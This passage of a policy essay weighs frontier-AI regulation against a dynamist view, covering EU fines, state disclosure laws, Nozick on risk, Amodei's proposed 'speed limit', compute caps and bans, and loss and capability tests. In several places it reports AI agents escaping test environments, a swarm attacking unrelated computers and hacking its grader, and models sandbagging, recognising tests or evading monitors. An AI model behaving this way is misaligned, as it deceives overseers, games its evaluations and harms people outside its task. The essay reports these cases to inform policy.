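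The EU's penalties are much heavier than the American ones. The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

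These powers go beyond disclosure. A fine for hiding test results makes information more reliable, but a power to take a model off the market lets officials decide whether the information is good enough. Developers might accept that power more readily if they could tell in advance which findings would lead to a restriction. Otherwise, they will face the same uncertainty as under a licensing system, even though they never applied for a license.

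### Many experiments or one rule

Postrel's criteria conflict on whether there should be one law or many. The criterion about lasting commitments favors a single national law, while the one about competition favors letting states make their own. Her idea of nested layers suggests having both, but someone still has to decide what belongs in each layer.

Having several laws causes fewer problems for disclosure than for most other kinds of regulation. A developer can usually satisfy both California and New York with one framework, and if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it will also meet California's 15-day limit. The problem would be far more serious if two states demanded incompatible designs. Both states also let their agencies accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, so Congress could create a common form without abolishing the state laws. Like the standard shipping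 container, a common form would let everyone send and read reports the same way, while states could still differ over what else they require.

Having several laws also helps less than it first appears. New York copied most of its text from California, so the two states are hardly testing different rules. Comparing their records won't show which state prevents more catastrophes, because the worst harms are rare and would spread across state lines. But states can usefully compare whether audits uncover false claims, how much audits cost, and how often shorter deadlines produce reports too hasty to be useful.

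New York's rules are as hard to avoid by relocating as California's, because the law covers companies that make their models available in the state, wherever they have their headquarters. This keeps companies from seeking out the most lenient state, a problem that also threatens private verifiers. But if all fifty states had such laws, companies would in practice have to meet the strictest requirement on each point nationwide.

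A federal floor for disclosure would leave states free to try more demanding rules, but those rules could still add up in this way. It would also need a test for which laws are stricter. A state law that requires annual audits but allows a month for incident reports could be more or less protective than a federal law with no audits and a three-day deadline. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by comparing each duty separately. The case for a floor is weaker when a state wants to block a model's release altogether, because the burden then also falls on people in other states, who had no vote on the decision. A state that is too lenient also endangers people elsewhere, who may die because of a model that their own state's laws could not have stopped.

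## The view that a few hard limits are themselves framework rules

A dynamist could argue for banning certain AI systems outright on the grounds that people in one state haven't consented to a danger just because legislators in another state tolerate it. Postrel's rules presuppose that the law protects people from force, and exposing strangers to a grave risk of death without their consent is a lot like using force against them. A ban on doing so can apply to everyone, last for generations and leave people free to build anything else. A ban that meets those conditions would belong with the laws against assault and murder, among the few very general rules that Postrel wants as the foundation of a legal system.

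Few dynamists would dispute the starting point, that nobody may start using force against other people. American libertarians of the 1960s and 1970s took this for granted even though they disagreed about whether there should be a government. As Warren (2026) recounts in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, followers of the novelist Ayn Rand wanted a minimal state, while the economist Murray Rothbard and his allies wanted private firms to sell protection and run the courts. Comparing risk to force is much harder to defend.

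### When a risk becomes a wrong

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted to answer Rothbard, took up the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictured rights as a boundary around each person that others may cross only with consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that these rights bind governments as well as individuals. A punch in the face clearly crosses the boundary, but Nozick asked how likely a punch or a death has to be before exposing someone to that risk also crosses it.

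One answer is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid any act whose expected harm exceeds a fixed amount. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the fixed amount could be no more than a penny. If a life counts as $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing you does a penny's worth of expected harm. Your neighbor might well exceed that by backing out of the driveway as you walk past. Nearly every act carries some such risk, so forbidding them all would rule out ordinary life. Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line anywhere else.

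Judging acts by their usefulness doesn't help a dynamist much. Nozick points out that a society might allow mines and trains but forbid people to play Russian roulette on passersby, even if the revolver had enough chambers to make the game no more dangerous. Somebody then has to decide which activities are valuable enough to permit, and Postrel's main complaint about technocrats is that they think they can make that judgment.

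Reciprocity is more promising. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to impose normal risks of death on one another, since each person gets to drive, for example, in return for letting others drive. Nozick objects that children who die never get their side of the bargain, but among adults it seems roughly fair. Frontier AI doesn't fit this description well. Suppose a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. If about 100 Americans a day die on the roads, that is about nine times an American's yearly risk of dying in traffic. Hardly any Americans will ever put the model's developer in similar danger. They may get better medicine in return, but nobody asked them whether that was enough.

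Nozick sees three ways to treat a risky act. The law can forbid it, allow it if the person pays anyone who actually gets hurt, or allow it if the person pays everyone exposed to the risk. Paying those who get hurt is ordinary liability, which fails when the harm far exceeds what the developer owns. Paying everyone exposed would be fairer, but Nozick expected the administrative costs to be enormous. For the model above, if a life is valued at $10 million, a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is worth $10,000 a person, so the payments alone would total $80 trillion for eight billion people. Few if any developers could pay even a hundredth of that.

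Nozick also imagines that people could sell, while alive, the right to compensation for their own deaths. A company would buy many of these rights and collect from whoever caused a death. That might work for car crashes, but after a global catastrophe the company would have nobody solvent to collect from, so it would pay almost nothing upfront for the right.

Defenders of hard limits can use this to draw a line that doesn't depend on probability alone. The law can let people act when they could pay for any harm they cause, but forbid acts whose harm nobody could pay for and whose victims never accepted the risk. Nozick thought a line might look less arbitrary if it rested on something other than probability, though he knew of no satisfactory theory that did this. The distinction would leave most AI products to liability. It also wouldn't ban Postrel's air bags and breast implants, since their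 dangers fall mainly on their users.

The distinction narrows the range of things that legislators might ban, but within that range they would still have to decide how small a chance of disaster is small enough. A hospital's virus laboratory, for example, also has some tiny chance of starting an epidemic whose damage nobody could pay for, yet hardly anyone wants to close every such laboratory.

### Compensation for the people a ban restrains

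A ban also restrains people who would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without an accident. Forbidding that person to drive makes other people safer but leaves the driver worse off, and Nozick thinks the others should compensate the driver, perhaps by paying for taxis. But he doesn't think people owe compensation to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or that a factory's neighbors owe it to the owner for giving up an efficient but very risky process. He limits compensation to bans that keep people from some common and important activity and leave them seriously worse off.

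A company banned from training a superintelligence seems comparable to the factory owner, because very few companies train frontier models and one that stops can still sell its existing models. If the ban also covers a university researcher who needs a few dozen chips, that researcher is more like the driver with epilepsy. Nozick's principle therefore favors limits that bind a few companies doing something unusual, and it makes broad limits expensive. Governments rarely compensate the people whom safety laws restrict, but asking them to would be a decent way to find out whether they had considered the burden on those people.

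Warren argues that Nozick's case for the state fails at every step. If so, an anarchist could accept everything above about risk and still deny that any government may enforce a ban. But that objection would apply equally to the contract law Postrel admires, which also needs somebody to enforce it.

### Weapons that nobody can aim

Rothbard reached a flat prohibition on nuclear weapons without estimating any probabilities. In his 1963 essay "War, Peace, and the State," he argued that people may use violence only against those who are committing it. A soldier can aim a rifle at an attacker, but anyone who drops a hydrogen bomb on a city will kill people who have attacked nobody. Rothbard concluded that nobody could justify using nuclear weapons or threatening to, and he put disarmament at the top of his political aims.

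His argument fits an AI system that its own makers can't control, because they can't limit its effects to people who deserve them or agreed to them. It fits ordinary frontier models poorly. They are more like the rifle in one respect, because a model that could help a terrorist grow a virus can also help a student pass chemistry.

Rothbard also opposed extending the use of force from certain harms to possible ones. In a 1977 reply to Nozick in the first issue of the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, he objected that once people may use force against an activity because they fear its risks, they can justify any tyranny. He would probably have wanted proof that a superintelligence was certain to escape control before letting anyone forbid it. His argument would not support a ban based on a one-in-ten chance of escape, though that is surely enough to worry about.

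### A ban that leaves other work alone

Existing law shows that a hard limit can be general and durable. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries from making or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because it doesn't list specific microbes, it also covers ones that people later learned to make with gene editing. Biologists have since developed vaccines and engineered crops without the convention directing their work.

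The drafters achieved this by making everything depend on purpose, which is what lawyers call a standard. A law against releasing any model likely to kill thousands of strangers would be just as general, but a developer with an unusual model couldn't be sure beforehand whether the law covered it. A ban on training a model with more than a stated number of operations would be more predictable but would match the danger less closely.

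Legislators could put the general prohibition in Postrel's bottom layer and the number in a layer above it that changes faster. Similarly, the law of homicide stays much the same for generations while officials revise the rules on storing explosives. But if developers look only at the number, it is effectively the law for them, and whoever is allowed to change it has a lot of power. A prohibition belongs in the bottom layer only if a judge could still apply it after the number became obsolete.

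### Rules that need time to form

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, made a different case for limits in a 2025 reply to Toner. He thinks Postrel's ideal is generally a good direction, but he argues that people can make lasting commitments only if the conditions those commitments assume also last, and that groups need time to work out nested rules. He draws on game theory, in which players who meet repeatedly under stable rules can learn to cooperate, but can't tell whether they are still in the same game if the payoffs keep changing.

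The fishers of Alanya took more than a decade to settle on their rota. If a new kind of boat had arrived every six months, each able to catch several times as much as the last, they would probably still not have agreed on one. AI developers have had safety frameworks for only a few years and have already rewritten them several times, partly because the models changed so much.

Manheim would remove obstacles to housing, energy and logistics, where the effects of change are fairly predictable. He wants a collective decision about whether to build AI smarter than people, though not about each new bridge. He thinks technologies usually change the conditions under which people live only slightly, but a few could lead to extinction or permanent dictatorship, which would prevent any further experiments.

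Manheim is right that dynamists can't take stable conditions for granted, but his reasoning could justify slowing many things. He draws on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, which warned in 1970 that change was already too fast for people to cope with. Americans then got personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, and Postrel could fairly say that they coped. Manheim suspects that Toffler was right but about thirty years early, and cites social media. Either way, needing time to adapt is a reason to ask for a slower pace, which is a more modest request than a permanent ban.

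### Amodei's speed limit

The head of Anthropic made that request in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI progress had been speeding up since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

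He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In 2023, when others called for a pause, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the danger.

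On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The most novel provision is a speed limit on self-improvement, which would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable frontier model to wait before using it to improve the next one. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

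This rule does fairly well by Postrel's criteria. Officials would not choose products or favor a particular firm, and each company would know the date its wait ended. As with a highway speed limit, the exact number is somewhat arbitrary and the rule has to bind everyone. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would let companies keep a promise to one another that none could keep alone without falling too far behind its rivals.

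It is hard to decide what counts as improving the next model. Anthropic's version lets staff use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Suppose an engineer asks it to fix a fault that both exposes a server to hackers and crashes training runs. The repair makes the company more secure, but it also makes the next model cheaper to train. Somebody has to judge whether the law allows the repair, because the length of the wait doesn't determine that.

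The wait may also be too short to matter much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even a 60-day wait adds only about a third of a year, whereas Amodei wanted one or two years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the developers to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop.

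A weak speed limit can still be a good kind of rule. Congress could lengthen the wait, just as a state can lower a speed limit. But every extra month has a bigger downside if other countries don't follow. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If the estimate of 126 days is right, a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead.

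Two other items on Amodei's list are permits, because someone would have to judge each model before the company could proceed. One would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training. The other would set capability thresholds that stop companies from training or deploying a more capable model unless its safety and security had improved to match. It would be misleading to defend these permits as framework rules just because they come in the same package as the speed limit.

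Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. This is a fair reason to check his proposal for favors to Anthropic. Amodei does not ask for the most obvious one, protection from lawsuits and state regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should be mainly a floor and that compliance should not shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, strongly agrees with him on both points.

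### Caps on research and on chips

Some people want much stricter limits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In its illustration, that share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

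The cap would partly appeal to a dynamist, because customers would get more out of existing models and could keep inventing uses for them. But it also dictates how a company divides its resources between research and sales, much as if a government told carmakers what fraction of their engineers could work on next year's model. That comes close to outcome-directing control. Larsen and Dean present the cap as a temporary measure. They don't expect a year's delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They suggest either Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own longer-term proposal, or Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence.

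MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and would have governments monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban would cover new models of a size that companies were already training in 2023. The limit is general and clear but, like a speed limit of 5 miles per hour, very restrictive. Its supporters have to show that the danger justifies ending nearly all large-scale experiments with general-purpose AI, including the harmless ones.

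Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines the forbidden class more narrowly in his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He would ban systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build systems with only one or two of these, such as a highly intelligent program that only answers questions, though he thinks systems with two would take major effort to manage. To enforce the ban, he suggests caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ operations per second on running a model. The idea behind the ban is closer to a framework rule than MIRI's, since it covers only one dangerous combination. But it forbids what the leading companies say they are trying to build, so they would probably still see it as interference.

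Other campaigns have asked governments to agree on prohibitions first and work out triggers later. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organizers gave examples of what might be prohibited, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, letting it copy itself without human approval, and using it to impersonate people. The following month, a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

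A ban on giving AI command of nuclear weapons is the best example of a dynamist prohibition on any of these lists. It concerns a specific dangerous act, would still make sense in fifty years, and doesn't restrict people who want to build ordinary software. The ban on superintelligence is more doubtful because of its condition about public support. Protecting strangers from a grave risk is different from making inventors wait for the public to approve an invention, which Postrel would strongly oppose.

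### Whether a limit on everyone means watching everyone

A ban on a catastrophic technology fails if even one group breaks it unnoticed. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Supporters of hard limits therefore need some way to catch violators, and critics fear that this will require watching everyone.

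Bostrom develops this thought in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and the threat of prison would not stop them all. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and at acting together. To illustrate such prevention, he describes a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, while software and officials watched for forbidden activity.

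Toner calls the paper probably her least favorite on existential risk. She answers that black balls would probably doom everyone anyway and that many dangerous inventions are only gray. She also objects that people in AI safety fixate on remedies for black balls and seem not to care how bad those remedies would be if no such technology exists.

Her point about remedies is her strongest objection to Bostrom's surveillance necklace. A government that could see into every home would itself be a catastrophe in most possible worlds, and Nozick's boundaries apply to such a government as much as to any developer. Her remark about doom is weaker, because someone who believed it would have good reason to try to prevent anyone from drawing a black ball.

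Preventing an invention can take much less surveillance than controlling one that everybody already has. Anyone can buy materials like glass and metal, but training a frontier model takes an enormous data center, which few companies own. A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run has to watch those companies, but once somebody publishes the weights, it would have to watch everyone with enough chips to run them. A dynamist who fears surveillance therefore has a reason to accept a narrow limit early.

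Amodei's speed limit would need the least monitoring of the current proposals. Its evaluators would work inside a handful of companies, as supervisors do in some banks. They would have to see how staff use a new model, which would intrude on those employees but wouldn't affect anyone else.

Compute reallocation would require more. Each company would log every job on its computers, including the user, chip type, time and data, and classify each job by whether it made models more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The log would include transcripts of customers' conversations, unless the company had agreed not to keep that customer's data. Many companies already store such transcripts, but a legal duty to log them would worry people who trust their AI provider more than they trust auditors or the police.

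On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. They include anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so the engineer above who fixed the server would use up part of the cap. With extra auditing, they think errors could stay around 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. They especially worry that companies might misclassify research or run it on outside computers. To catch a company that rents outside computers, an auditor would need records from the businesses that own them, so the monitoring would spread beyond AI developers.

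MIRI's draft would go further by requiring governments to locate and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly half a million dollars. Many universities and small businesses have clusters that large. This monitoring would be closer to how governments track nuclear material than to a camera around everyone's neck, but it would subject thousands of organizations to inspection in order to restrain a few.

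The number could also grow. If researchers found ways to train an equally capable model with a third as much computation each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. Governments that wanted to keep the same capability out of reach would have to inspect smaller and smaller owners, or else stop people from discovering more efficient methods. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training. For a dynamist, that is far worse than inspecting data centers, because it forbids people to learn things and tell others about them. A temporary limit could expire before governments had to go that far, but its supporters could then no longer defend it as one of the lasting rules that underlie Postrel's legal order.

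## Whether a line can be drawn where the danger is

MIRI's draft ban and California's disclosure law both use a count of arithmetic operations to estimate danger. If the count is a poor guide, such a rule burdens people whose experiments would have harmed nobody and misses some experiments that could harm many people. A dynamist should object to both mistakes, because the first hinders useful trial and error and the second leaves strangers unprotected.

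### What counting operations gets right

Engineers usually estimate the count before training. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens it will learn from (short pieces of text, often part of a word), and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector can later check the figure against how many chips the developer ran and for how long.

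The count also fits Postrel's preference for generic units, and it leaves little room for favoritism because no government official has to judge the model.

The model in the example falls between the two compute thresholds that lawmakers have enacted. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP and has no revenue test, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ and apply their main duties only to developers with more than about $500 million in revenue. The EU threshold is flexible, since a developer can argue that a model above it isn't especially risky, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

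In April 2025, only about two publicly available models had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and about 30 had taken more than 10²⁵. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the growth of those numbers. They assumed that the world's computation for AI would increase about fourfold a year and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models much as they had since 2017. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above the American threshold of 10²⁶ (45 to 148). The counts may be low because their database leaves out obscure models, but developers will never offer some of these models in Europe or America.

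A law written with two models in mind could therefore cover about 80 within four years. This growth matters much more if the law bans the models than if it requires a published safety framework for each, because a ban would stop 80 projects, while the frameworks would mean a lot to read.

### Frontier models under the threshold

Lawmakers care about computation only as an indicator of what a model can do, and on December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer gave them reason to doubt that it is a reliable one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them considerably less. Some of them had advanced the frontier. A Chinese account of the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the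 frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments and producing synthetic training data, which a threshold on the final training run does not count.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computers. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, and guessed that Anthropic's best ones, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶. If so, California's law covers the most worrying models for now. But Nesov also supposed that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods discovered since could cut the requirement to about a third. A new model of the same ability would then sit right at California's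 threshold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. In two years it will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. The table applies the same rate to the main numbers in current laws and proposals.

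| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time until a model as able as today's 10²⁶ model falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | SB 53, RAISE Act, draft Great American AI Act, Future of Life Institute's model bill | None |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 1 year 3 months |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposed ban on training | 2 years 7 months |
| 10²² | MIRI's proposed monitoring | 5 years 2 months |

The calculation assumes that a developer knows the latest methods. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so a small group would usually reach the same point later. Even so, lowering a threshold tenfold keeps it useful for only about 15 months longer.

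Anthropic has asked for that reduction, to 10²⁵ for large developers, since June, according to 凤凰网. In October, David Sacks objected to a bill that used that threshold and said Anthropic had written the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." Anthropic and Sacks could both be right, because a fixed number covers more developers as training budgets grow, while better methods allow a given dangerous ability to be reached below it.

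Training totals also leave out the computation people use to run a model after training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of this computation by giving AI agents the same tasks with increasingly large token budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model with 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80 percent chance of completing hacking exercises that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens and the same training total, it did equally well on exercises that take a skilled person about 4 hours.

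Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code to see whether it breaks into a system. Hacking is therefore one of the abilities that a wealthy user can most easily buy for a model below the threshold. Extra tokens help less with some other tasks. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token allowance.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

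Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. This would measure what training achieves instead of what goes into it. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over text it hasn't seen. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 40 percent chance would have a loss of 0.92. If it gave 50 percent, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

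Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example by a better method than reading a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

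OpenAI is already close to that range. An unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732, down from 0.904 for GPT-4o. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or almost a year and a half at the older one. A company that agreed to stop at 0.70 might therefore have to stop quite soon.

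The great advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that a company can't get around it by finding a way to train the same model with a sixth of the computation, because the model's loss stays the same. Loss also sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't become useless the way a benchmark does once models answer nearly all its questions. Researchers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results and can bring dangers of its own.

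Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the companies test on different text and cut text into tokens differently. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's measure and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's, but these figures can't be compared directly. David Manheim, posting as Davidmanheim (2026), points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 150. If one company cuts the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses will be 1 and 0.75. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would correct this. An outside body could also test every company's models on the same secret passage, but it would have to guard the passage carefully, because a model trained on it would have a misleadingly low loss.

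Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly equal losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

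The second is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product. They could change how the last part of pretraining works, or test the model on text formatted slightly differently from its training text. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted to look worse on the general index would have to sell a worse model or lie about the one it had.

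The third drawback Kaplan raises is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize the reward instead of doing what people want, and Anthropic uses thousands of separate training environments, any of which might contain such a mistake. In support, Kaplan published results from automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better. Among four recent Claude models, the larger ones scored better, from 3.19 for the smallest to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the largest.

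The first drawback is the most convincing, because OpenAI's own models demonstrate it. The evidence for the third comes from only four models from one company, which isn't enough to establish it, and Kaplan concedes that the largest was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since its finer tokens would make its models look closer to a common limit than OpenAI's if nobody corrected for the difference. But Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could allow a limit that covers reinforcement learning too, so the two companies may not disagree much.

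Even with better measurement, both also face the problem that a model's loss may not show how dangerous it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. METR's analysis also suggests that the relationship between loss and capability isn't stable. OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster this year than before, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of capability haven't sped up to match. An agreed limit of 0.70 could therefore be exact and enforceable but still far from the level at which models become dangerous.

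Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: the general capability index, applied after all training is complete; tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and how much of the company's AI research AI is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes ways to track the last of these, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The outside evaluators whom Amodei also wants inside each company could examine unreleased models, which matters because Anthropic's best unreleased model scores 186.3 on the index, against 179.4 for the best one that customers can use.

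This would give a much fuller picture than one number, but it makes a poor bright line. Suppose a model scores high on general capability and low on evading its monitors, and AI did a third of the work of building it. Someone has to decide what those results mean together. Companies could agree in advance on a rule, such as stopping when any measure crosses its limit, but they would first have to choose a limit for each.

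### Tests of dangerous abilities

If lawmakers fear that a model will help someone make a pathogen, they could have somebody test for that directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes three ways to do it. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare a new model with an older one that experts have already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, it is probably no more dangerous.

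Testers can also look for a bottleneck. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can talk a novice through laboratory work. The third and most expensive way is to simulate much of the attack with harmless substitutes and compare how often novices succeed with and without the model.

Each method relies on people's judgment. Experts have to choose the right bottleneck, and if they choose wrongly, the model may pass a test of something that was never the obstacle. Simulations involve fewer assumptions, but their results can be hard to interpret. If 4 of 40 novices succeed without a model and 8 of 40 succeed with it, the model may have doubled their chances or made no difference, since luck alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. A bigger experiment would help settle which,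 but lawmakers would still have to decide whether going from 10 percent to 20 percent counts as "real help."

Testers also have to decide how many tokens a model may use. AISI estimated that the best models could do hacking exercises that take a person about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and ones that take about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. A law covering models that can do an eight-hour hacking job would therefore apply to the same model only at the higher limit. In another AISI test, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

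Legislators could write a token budget into the law, but it would go out of date too, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Over the past year, the best models' hacking abilities have improved about 60 percent faster when measured with AISI's larger budget than with its smaller one. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. A legal test could require the same check, so that a developer couldn't make a model look harmless by ending the test early.

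A model that completes a simulated attack has shown that it can, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability. It may have had a poor prompt, too few tokens or training that made it refuse. It may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, which would make failures even harder to interpret.

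METR (October 2026) faced this problem in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

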